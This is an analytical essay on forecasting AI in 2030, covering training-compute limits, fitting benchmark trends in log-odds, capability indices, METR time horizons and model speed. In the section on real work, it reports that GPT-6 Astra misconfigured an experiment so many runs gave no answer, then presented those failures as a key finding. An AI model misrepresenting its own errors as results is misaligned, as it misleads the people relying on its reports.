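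A 32,000-fold increase over the decade from 2020 is growth of 2.8-fold a year. That is well below the historical pace, so Steinhardt's central figure already allowed for a considerable slowdown.

### Two higher estimates

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 20 times Steinhardt's figure and about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. Extrapolating the trend gives the same result, since the largest runs at the time used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and six years of 4-fold annual growth multiplies that by 4,096. The paper's new contribution was to check whether suppliers could support runs of that size.

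A year later, Epoch AI estimated that training runs would reach about 10²⁹ FLOP if trends continued. Its *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a summary of the 2025 report, put the cost of the necessary chip cluster above $100 billion. That covers the whole facility, which a developer would use for several models, so each model's share would be in the billions.

The 2025 figure looks low for a trend estimate. The report describes 2030 models as using 1,000 times the compute of the largest models of its day, which fits 10²⁹ FLOP only if those models used 10²⁶. But Epoch AI elsewhere estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶. If compute grew 4-fold a year from there, it would reach 5 × 10²⁹ in five years. Growth of only 2.9-fold a year would be enough to reach 10²⁹.

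These numbers are estimates of different things, which matters when grading them. Steinhardt gave a central guess about what would happen. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 what would be possible, and in 2025 what would happen on current trends. If the largest run of 2030 used 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, Steinhardt would have come closest, but the 2024 finding could still be right, since companies may choose not to do the largest run they could.

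### What could stop the growth

The ranges below are Epoch AI's 2024 estimates. The dates draw on its 2025 work, and the date for chips is a rough calculation from its figures. An H100 is an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, and analysts count other chips as "H100-equivalents" according to their computing power.

| Constraint | Likely supply in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) | When it might bind |
|---|---|---|---|
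| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 2028 or later |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2028 or later |
| Chips for training | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | About 2029 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | About 2027 for public text alone |
| Investment | No estimate | No estimate | After 2028 |

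Epoch AI also found that delays in passing results between chips would not limit training runs below about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s. With cooling and other equipment, each chip needs up to 1,700 watts, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. The larger run uses 5,000 times as much compute and would need 5,000 times the power if nothing else changed. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, a switch to less precise arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed 24-fold, to about 6 gigawatts.

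The assumption that training runs will get longer is the shakiest. A developer who trains a model for too long risks being overtaken by a rival who starts later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI puts the useful limit at about nine months. Run length had been growing 1.4-fold a year, so Epoch AI expected the largest runs to reach that limit around 2027. But the 2025 report mentions signs that runs had already settled at about two months, close to the 72 days that Llama took. If runs don't get longer, the same calculation gives 17 gigawatts.

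The United States has about 1,200 gigawatts of generating capacity, so even 17 gigawatts is a small share. Getting the power to the right place in time is harder. Companies can build gas and solar plants in under two years, but a new transmission line takes about ten, and the average wait to connect a new plant to the grid had reached five years. Developers can get around local shortages by spreading a training run across several sites, as Google did for Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI thought power was unlikely to be a bottleneck before 2028 and that any later shortage could be solved.

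**Chips.** A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer can get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply must be about 100 million. In 2024, factories could make enough processors but were short of high-bandwidth memory and of capacity for packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into a finished unit. Epoch AI expected AI chip production to grow by 30% to 100% a year.

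The largest training runs have been growing faster than the world's stock of chips. This was possible because a frontier run in 2025 used only about 2.5% of installed capacity. Runs are growing about 4.5-fold a year and the stock 2.3-fold, so that share roughly doubles each year. Epoch AI thought the best-supplied company could give at most 26% of installed capacity to one run, and at this rate runs would pass that limit in early 2029. After that, runs could grow only as fast as the stock, unless they became longer or one company took a larger share of the chips.

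**Data.** Under the Chinchilla law, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 800 trillion tokens. The largest known training sets in 2024 had about 15 trillion, and Epoch AI estimated that the whole indexed web held about 500 trillion after duplicates were removed. That much text would be more than enough for the 180 trillion tokens in Steinhardt's projection, but it would support a run of only 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The 2025 report warned that developers might use up public text before 2027, but its summary said there was enough until at least 2027, so the date is rough.

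Images and video could supply roughly another 400 trillion tokens, depending on how many tokens of text one image is worth. Epoch AI's central guess was 22, from a range of 2 to 290, which is partly why the range for data in the table is so wide. Developers can also train on text that models produce. This works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek began with tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and generated trillions of tokens while training its R1 model to reason. In such subjects, developers can make up for a shortage of text mainly by using more compute, but the shortage may remain where answers are hard to check.

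**Investment.** Epoch AI argued that existing spending plans already covered growth to 2028, and that AI companies' revenue, which had been tripling each year, would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030 if that trend continued. A recession, a war or strict regulation could end this growth. So could a few disappointing models, if companies then decided to earn money from the models they had and stopped training much larger ones. Of the four constraints, investment could bind most suddenly, because it depends on investors' willingness to spend, which can change within a month.

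### Where growth stands in late 2026

Training compute for leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, according to the November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. A six-year average can hide a recent slowdown, and the latest runs are hard to measure because companies seldom publish their compute. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest models of 2026, probably including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which is 2.6 times the estimate for Grok 4 a year earlier. It projects 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028, which would pass Steinhardt's figure two years early.

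If the largest run in 2026 uses 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the compute used in the largest run has to grow 1.7-fold a year to reach 10²⁸ FLOP in 2030, 3-fold to reach 10²⁹, and 3.5-fold to reach 2 × 10²⁹. Steinhardt's figure of 10²⁸ now looks too low unless investment stops fairly soon. The two higher figures require growth to stay near its historical pace through the years when power and chips may become scarce.

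Single models are an unreliable guide to the trend in compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains why OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. Yet the company's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and much of this goes on experiments. A forecast therefore has to specify whether it covers only the final run or all the compute used to develop the model.

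Chip supply has kept up with Epoch AI's 2024 projection. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from 6-fold in 2023. Epoch AI's model had the number of chips growing by 30% to 100% a year and their speed by 44% a year, which together give 1.9- to 2.9-fold annual growth. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

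The largest data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. The record in August 2024 was 80,000, according to Epoch AI's data. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that 1.5 to 2 million H100s could support a training run of 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If its owner used it for nothing else, a site of this size might therefore already support a run within a factor of about two of Steinhardt's projection for 2030.

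Power capacity is also growing fast enough to keep up with the trend. The largest sites now draw about a gigawatt, and builders can finish one in about two years. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, it would reach 10 gigawatts in 2029, which is the amount the trend implies for the largest training runs of 2030.

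Training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year, faster than the 2- to 3-fold projected in the 2025 report. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

The companies that build most of the data centres are starting to come under financial strain. The Next Web (2026) reported in July that analysts' forecasts of their 2026 AI investment had risen since January from about $485 billion to $730 billion. Investment at Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle was growing about 70% a year, while the cash their businesses generated was growing 23%. At those rates, investment would exceed the cash generated around the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet had by then raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*.

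In an August 2026 case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. That seems right for the next year or two, since four of the five companies hold large cash reserves and all are profitable. But until recently the companies could pay for the growth themselves. Now they increasingly need lenders and shareholders to agree to it, which makes a sudden stop more plausible than it was when Steinhardt wrote.

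### Predictions that survive a halt in spending

Suppose a forecaster predicts that AI models will have a certain ability in 2030, but investors pull out in 2028. If the prediction fails, it will be hard to tell whether the forecaster misjudged the technology or the stock market. A conditional prediction, of the form "if A happens, B will happen", separates these two errors because people grade it only if A happens.

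Epoch AI came close to this in 2024 when it wrote that, "if pursued", growth to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP might bring advances as drastic as those from GPT-2 to GPT-4. But it gave no rule for deciding whether companies had pursued that growth. The condition needs resolution criteria as careful as those for the outcome.

Training compute is a tempting choice of condition but a poor one. When developers publish too little, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores. A prediction that models with a certain compute will reach a certain score would then be partly circular. It is safer to use the amount of computing capacity that companies have. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents public estimates for five leading developers, which could settle a claim such as this one:

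> If Epoch AI's central estimates on 30 June 2029 show that the five developers together used at least four times as much computing capacity at the end of 2028 as at the end of 2026, an AI system will score at least 95% on the Remote Labor Index by 31 December 2030. If the estimates show less than that, or are no longer available, this prediction is void.

A fourfold rise in two years is slower than recent growth, so the claim would still hold if a few data centers were delayed, but not if investment collapsed. Fixing the date for checking Epoch AI's estimates prevents a dispute if Epoch AI later revises them.

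A forecaster could avoid being graded by choosing a condition that will probably fail. To prevent this, they should also give the probability of the condition itself and a second prediction for the case where it fails. For example, they might put 70% on the fourfold rise, 80% on the score if it happens, and 50% on the score if it doesn't. Their overall probability for the score is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 71%. People will be able to grade two of the three numbers whether or not the rise happens, provided that the source is still available.

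The gap between 80% and 50% doesn't measure how much the extra compute helps, because companies buy more chips when their models are improving and investors are more likely to leave when models disappoint. Compute and ability would therefore tend to rise together even if the last few billion dollars of chips made little difference. An AI system could also score 95% in 2027, before anyone knew whether the condition would hold, and then both conditional predictions would come true regardless of what companies spent in 2028.

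## Projecting task performance from past trends

A forecast of compute does not establish what AI models will be able to do in 2030. To predict that, forecasters usually make a first-order forecast of performance, which uses time as a proxy for the combined effect of compute, data and better training methods. They can base it on scores on a single benchmark, on a scale that combines many benchmarks, or on the length of the tasks that models can finish.

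### Fitting a curve to one benchmark

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* extrapolates scores on individual benchmarks. It argues that once models start to make real progress on a task, they tend to keep improving predictably as developers scale them up, so Epoch AI looked for benchmarks on which scores were already rising. For software, it used SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix real faults reported in open-source programs, and RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks that take a person about eight hours. For mathematics, its benchmarks ranged from a school competition exam to FrontierMath, which has questions up to expert level.

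Scores on a benchmark tend to follow an S-shaped curve over time. At first, nearly every question is too hard and progress is slow. Scores then climb quickly, and level off when only the hardest questions remain.

Before fitting such a curve, a forecaster has to decide which scores to use. Epoch AI kept only top-performing models, because developers also release small, cheap ones whose scores would lower the curve. A common rule is to keep a score only if it beat every earlier one. These record scores slightly overstate ability, because when several models are equally good, the luckiest one sets the record.

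The next step is to rescale the scores between chance and perfect. A model that guesses on a four-option test gets 25%, so a score of 25% shows no ability at all. The formula is

rescaled score = (score − chance) / (maximum − chance)

GPT-3's 43.9% on MMLU becomes 25%, and GPT-4's 86.4% becomes 82%. Forecasters normally set the maximum at 100%.

They then convert the scores to log-odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model that succeeds 80% of the time has odds of 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

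log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Unlike percentages, which stop at 0 and 100, log-odds have no limits. An S-shaped curve in percentages becomes a straight line when converted to log-odds. The forecaster fits this line, extends it to the target date, and converts the result back into a percentage.

The last step is to add a 90% band, using the scatter of past scores around the line to estimate how far a future record might fall from it. The band has a 90% chance of containing that record only if the trend continues. The scatter doesn't measure the chance that investors will leave or that somebody will invent a better training method, so the forecaster's range for 2030 should be wider than the fitted one.

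Kaliaperumal (2026), in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, fitted a line of this kind to 14 scores on SWE-bench Verified. The odds of fixing a fault rose 5.8-fold a year, and the best score went from 49% in October 2024 to 97% in July 2026. Progress was uneven, and between May and November 2025 the milestones Kaliaperumal lists rose only from 72.5% to 76.8%. A forecaster who drew a line through the October 2024 and November 2025 scores would have predicted about 88% for July 2026, or four times as many failures as there were. Part of the late jump may reflect who ran the tests, because the series mixes developers' own results with an independent tester's, and every score above 90% comes from the tester.

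### A worked example with the Remote Labor Index

The same method can test the claim that AI will score at least 80% on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, by the end of 2027. The highest score was 2.5% in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Models can't complete these projects by guessing, so the scores don't need to be rescaled for chance.

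| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, October 2025 | ln(0.025 / 0.975) | −3.66 |
| Log-odds, November 2026 | ln(0.413 / 0.587) | −0.35 |
| Rise per year | 3.31 × 12 / 13 | 3.06 |
| Log-odds, November 2027 | −0.35 + 3.06 | 2.71 |
| Score, November 2027 | 1 / (1 + e^−2.71) | 94% |

By this calculation, the odds rose 21-fold a year, and the line passes 80% around June 2027, half a year before the deadline. A straight line through the percentages themselves would reach only 77% in November 2027 and 82% by the end of December.

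A straight line can always be drawn exactly through two points, so there is no scatter from which to estimate an uncertainty band. The first point is also uncertain, because 2.5% of 240 projects is only six. If the best system had passed three or nine by luck, the forecast would have been 97% or 91%, respectively. The July 2026 record of 15.8% adds a third point, but the three don't fall on a straight line, since log-odds rose by 2.7 a year up to July and 4.0 a year after it. The difference may be a real acceleration, or it may come from changes to the test setup or from comparing a leaderboard score with one reported by a developer.

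The unknown ceiling is a bigger problem. If one project in five has a brief too ambiguous for any AI delivery to pass, or a professional's version that the judges would always prefer, the maximum score is 80%. A curve rescaled to that maximum passes through the same two scores, 2.5% and 41.3%, but it gives 77% in November 2027 and never quite reaches 80%. We can't tell from these scores which curve is right, because the curves separate only near the top.

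Faulty benchmarks are common enough to make this a practical worry. In one batch of reviews, Epoch AI graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and had too little information to judge another four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A probability of about 75% for the freelance claim seems reasonable, though the fitted line alone would suggest near-certainty.

### What Epoch AI projected for 2030

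Epoch AI extrapolated trends in benchmark scores and concluded that AI in 2030 will be able to write complex scientific software from a plain-language description, help mathematicians turn a proof sketch into a form a computer can check, and answer open-ended questions about biology lab procedures. It expected many sciences to have assistants comparable to the coding assistants of 2025.

Epoch AI was more cautious about effects. It predicted, based on studies of programmers, that such assistants would eventually make people 10% to 20% more productive at the tasks they help with. Six of the seven studies had found gains of 20% to 70%, but the seventh, which Epoch AI considered arguably the most thorough, found a 20% slowdown. Epoch AI also expected that few if any drugs approved by 2030 would have benefited from AI tools, because trials take years.

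Epoch AI called its list of abilities a "minimal baseline", meaning tasks on which progress was already visible and likely to continue. So far the list has been a very safe prediction. AI systems had nearly solved SWE-bench Verified ten months after the report came out. The report's example of a task with no upward trend was proving a substantial new theorem without human help, and AI systems were doing that in 2026.

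A trend-based list will usually leave out the most surprising abilities. Anyone who reads it as a full description of AI in 2030 will therefore expect too little, even if every item is correct.

### Combining many benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified went from hard to nearly solved in under two years. According to Kaliaperumal, MMLU could distinguish good models from better ones for about four years, and GLUE, an older language test, for about two. A single benchmark therefore rarely lasts long enough to support a forecast five years ahead.

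Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many benchmarks into one scale. They give each model a capability number C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is the function that turns log-odds back into a percentage. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope is high if the benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, since a small gain in capability then unlocks most of them at once.

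GPT-2 would get zero on FrontierMath, and the newest models would get nearly everything right on an easy test from 2019, so no single test can compare them well. But models released in between share tests with both older and newer models, which makes it possible to place them all on one scale. Ho and colleagues gathered 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and used only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. They then fitted each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope so that the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. Because such a scale has no natural zero or unit, they gave the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

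The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The fit used no release dates, so the method did not force progress to look linear.

Epoch AI keeps a running index of model capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI found that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. Extending a line through the reasoning models' record scores up to June 2026 gives a score of about 168 in early November 2026.

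Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. This is about 6 points above the trend line, or five months ahead of it. Recent models' 90% intervals extend roughly 3 points either way, so measurement error probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Bogaart and colleagues mention the idea that AI is speeding up AI research, but warn that the score is "just one data point". That caution seems right, since a developer that releases an unusually large model will briefly beat the trend even if the trend hasn't changed.

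The new score makes one older forecast look low. Ho and colleagues extended their trend line to October 2028 and projected a capability of 4.4 units. That converts to roughly 192 on the index, based on the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on each scale. Fable 5.2 covered more than half the distance from GPT-5 to 192 in the first 13 of the forecast's 36 months.

A model's overall score can hide differences between its skills. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) at release, with 170 on mathematics and 164 on software. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 on software. Epoch AI later gave Astra's overall score as 169, so a prediction about the index needs a rule for handling revisions. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes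 one such revision, which Bogaart and colleagues found changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about 1 point on average.

The log-odds of 100% are infinite, so the software has to replace a perfect score with something slightly lower, a step called clipping. The choice of replacement is arbitrary but makes a large difference, since the log-odds of 99% are 4.6 and those of 99.9% are 6.9. Tim H (2026) criticised the revised index on this point in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The problem will grow as models get more perfect scores, unless researchers keep adding harder tests.

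The index has no ceiling, so a forecaster can extend its trend to 2030 without reaching a 100% limit. At 14 points a year, the record would reach about 226 by the end of 2030, and the gain over Fable 5.2 would be two and a half times the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. This forecast can be checked, but it is hard to use for planning because nobody can look up what a model that scores 226 can do.

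### Time horizons

Human time is easier to interpret. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measures the length of the tasks a model can finish by how long they take a person. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) summarises its original method. METR assembled 170 tasks, ranging from single operations on a computer to problems in AI research. For each task, it estimated how long a person who knew the field but had never seen the task would need. It then ran each model on the tasks repeatedly and fitted an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.

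A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model itself may finish those tasks in minutes.

METR originally found that the best models' time horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. Growth has since been faster. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Epoch AI found that the trend sped up by 40% in October 2024. Liu and colleagues inferred each task's difficulty from which models solve it, and estimated a doubling time of about six months. They used METR's human completion times to convert difficulty into hours, so their estimate is only partly independent of METR's.

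Small differences in doubling time produce large differences in the projected time horizon by 2030. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). The table projects that figure forward at three doubling times, counting 2,000 hours as a working year.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | November 2026 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 days | 3.3-fold | 10 hours | 1,500 hours (9 months of work) |
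| 185 days | 3.9-fold | 13 hours | 3,700 hours (almost 2 years) |
| 135 days | 6.5-fold | 24 hours | 57,000 hours (28 years) |

The fastest and slowest projections for November 2026 differ by a factor of 2.3, which is small enough to be measurement error. By the end of 2030 they differ by a factor of 37. Under the slowest projection, a system could then handle a long project, while under the fastest it could do most of a career's work as a single task.

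A forecast that gives task horizons in weeks needs to define "week." Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predict METR's horizons fairly well, and they projected a horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. But their formula gives about 1,900 hours for a capability score of 4.4, which is 11 weeks of work around the clock or 48 weeks of 40 hours.

### Long tasks and reliability

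Time horizons get harder to measure as they grow. Getting a reliable average for a month-long task means paying several skilled professionals for a month each, and some of them will fail. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) points out that METR averages only the successful human attempts and uses a rough estimate where nobody succeeded. Counting the failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were systematically off by as much as people usually differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

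The doubling time was much more stable. It changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that lengthens all task times by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler identifies one exception that can't be tested with the available data. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and true horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

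Tasks that take people longer aren't always harder for models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By Ho and colleagues' formula, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes and o1, from the end of 2024, about 46. Models thus crossed most of this easy range in 2023 and 2024, and the growth in horizons in those years overstates how much they improved. The faster growth of 2025 was on longer tasks, where gains are harder, so it looks more impressive after Fithian's correction.

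By November 2026, METR was itself warning that model capabilities relevant to AI R&D were getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results, based mainly on a test of speeding up the training of a small language model and on information from Anthropic. A precise time horizon for the newest models would suggest more certainty than anyone has.

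The forecast also depends on the success rate chosen. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo. If both horizons double every seven months, models will reach 80% success on two-hour tasks about 17 months after they reach 50%. At the 2025 pace, the gap would be 11 months.

A model that succeeds half the time can be useful when answers are quick to check and the task is easy to retry. It is of little use where mistakes are hard to spot, as in bookkeeping. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about 30 seconds. That figure is unreliable, since a few faulty tasks can lower the top of the curve and Fithian found that the curve's assumptions fail for short tasks. Even so, a claim that AI will "do month-long projects by 2030" could come true at a 50% success rate years before it does at 99%.

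### Units for claims about 2030

The benchmarks that people quote in 2026 will mostly be useless by 2030. If the Remote Labor Index reaches 94% in 2027, or levels off at a ceiling of 80%, people will learn almost nothing from its score about progress over the following three years. A forecaster who predicts "above 95% in 2030" is predicting only that progress won't stop almost immediately, which reveals little about what AI models will be able to do in 2030.

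A claim about 2030 therefore needs a unit that keeps moving. Hours of human work is one, and the cost of an accepted project is another, since it can keep falling after every project passes. For example:

> By 31 December 2030, an AI system will complete at least 80% of 50 unpublished software projects, each of which took a skilled professional between 150 and 200 hours, for less than the professional was paid.

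At the slowest pace in the table, the 80% horizon would be about 280 hours by then, so the claim allows for some slowdown. Checking it would be expensive, because fifty projects of 175 hours each come to 8,750 hours of professional work, or $875,000 at $100 an hour. The forecaster would need to find a funder or use finished projects for which a company has kept good records of the time spent.

### Tasks still at zero, and sudden gains

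Forecasters cannot fit a trend to a task that no model has ever completed, because the log-odds of 0% are minus infinity. A model that scores zero may still have a small ability. With a true success rate of 1.2%, it would fail all 240 projects in a set about one time in twenty. At the pace of improvement on the Remote Labor Index, success rates would rise from 1% to 18% after one year and 82% after two. A score of zero in 2026 is therefore compatible with anything from no progress to near-mastery by 2029.

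Combined scales don't fully solve this, because estimating a benchmark's difficulty also requires models that do reasonably well on it. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, where most models still score near zero, so their forecasts for those benchmarks are likely too pessimistic.

Scores can also jump. Kaliaperumal recounts that the record on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, rose from 7.8% to 30.2% in July 2026. GPT-6 Astra later reached 62.7% under the standard test setup. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty.

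Some apparent jumps in performance are smooth progress measured with an all-or-nothing score. Suppose a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete 0.5% of such tasks. At 95% it will complete 8%, and at 99% it will complete 61%. Someone who had measured single steps could have predicted this sudden rise in completed tasks. For a task that models always fail, the best approach is therefore to score the parts separately and work out how reliable each must become. This works if the parts are known and models can already do some of them. It won't predict a jump that comes from a skill nobody has measured.

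### When training methods change

A sound forecasting method can still produce a large error, as happened when reasoning models arrived. According to Epoch AI, the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year up to April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. Extending the earlier trend from the June 2024 record score of 130 would have given a forecast of about 149 for November 2026. The actual record was 174, and the 25-point error is larger than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the exact size of the acceleration is too.

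Epoch AI looked for an acceleration on four measures and found it on three. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Developers had not concentrated their new training on such restricted conditions, which may explain the steady pace. But the index also had only about a year of data from before the speedup on the other measures, so Epoch AI could have missed an acceleration.

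Epoch AI defends trend projection by noting that many researchers had predicted better ways to use compute while a model is answering, and that the breakthrough came once models were large enough for this to work. That supports the idea that scaling drives progress, but it would not have let anyone predict the new slope. Epoch AI concedes that such breakthroughs are "inherently hard to predict". Forecasters can still allow for them by checking how often the slope has changed. It has clearly changed once since 2021, so a range for 2030 should include both a similar acceleration and a return to the slower pace.

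### Benchmarks and real work

A rising score may reflect training aimed at the test. After Claude Opus 5 set its record on ARC-AGI-3, it did no better than two rivals on a separate set of puzzles called Witness. Kaliaperumal takes this as a sign that Anthropic had trained the model on material similar to ARC-AGI-3. The model had improved, but by less than the record implied.

Epoch AI argues that training towards benchmarks distorts trends less than it distorts comparisons between two models on one day. Developers trained towards older benchmarks too, and solving those still coincided with real gains in ability. The argument holds if the amount of targeting stays about the same, since a constant exaggeration doesn't change the slope. If developers target benchmarks more each year, part of the slope comes from the added targeting, and the only way to find out is to test models on work that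 nobody has turned into a benchmark.

Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. In October 2026 the top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Every piece of work would still have needed revision or been rejected.

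Hong and colleagues warn against reading 65% as two-thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer-length limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's house style. The models did better at programming and data analysis, which are clearly defined tasks and also the kinds of work that benchmarks mostly cover.

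A second round in November included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models, including these two, met the employee standard. A model can evidently lead the index and still be unready to take over this kind of work. The first round used 11 tasks from one research group, so the test can't show how far the same is true for other employers.

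The requirements behave like the steps of a long task. If a piece of work had ten independent requirements, a model that met each one 65% of the time would meet all ten in about 1% of cases, while a model that met each one 95% of the time would do so in 60%. Employers could therefore find little work they can hand over completely for several years, and then a great deal within one or two. One task, basic chart-making, has already reached that point. Hong and colleagues removed it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. A curve fitted to later rounds will make progress look slower than it is unless the removed task is counted as a success.

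## Projecting speed, parallel copies and cost

Two models that can do the same work may differ greatly in how fast they do it, how many copies their owners can run, and what each result costs. Steinhardt derived GPT2030's speed and number of copies from quantities measurable in 2023. Most of his steps are sound, but one figure in his post is 25 times too high. His unit of work is also less informative now that models write long chains of thought before they answer.

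### Words per minute

People speak at about 160 words a minute, read at about 300, and can follow sped-up speech at about 400. Steinhardt took his figure for thinking, 380 words a minute, from a study of inner speech. At four tokens for every three words, that is about 500 tokens a minute, or 8.3 a second.

The same study also gives a much higher figure. People tend to think in fragments, and expanding these into whole sentences gives a rate of about 4,200 words a minute. Language models write whole sentences, which is a reason to use the higher figure. GPT2030, at 1,900 words a minute, would then think at less than half human speed. *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions* (Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel, 2016) found that people produce full sentences faster in their heads than aloud, but it relied on self-timed measurements. Since the human baseline could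 be off by a factor of ten, a prediction about speed is easier to check in tokens a second. Five times human speed, or 1,900 words a minute, is about 42 tokens a second.

Lev McKinney ran the 2023 speed tests for Steinhardt by asking each model to count up from 1 and timing outputs of different lengths. Fitting a line to the times separates the initial delay from the steady rate. GPT-4 wrote 493 tokens a minute, almost exactly the human figure, and GPT-3.5 wrote 1,641. In a family of small open models, making the model k times larger divided its speed by about k^0.6.

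Larger models run more slowly, while better chips and software speed them up. Steinhardt was unsure which effect would be larger, and put his median for 2030 at 5 times human speed because he thought that going faster would bring diminishing practical benefits. That reasoning fits a chatbot whose answers a person reads, but reading speed stopped being a useful target once models had to reason at length and work through many steps on their own, as Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models* explains.

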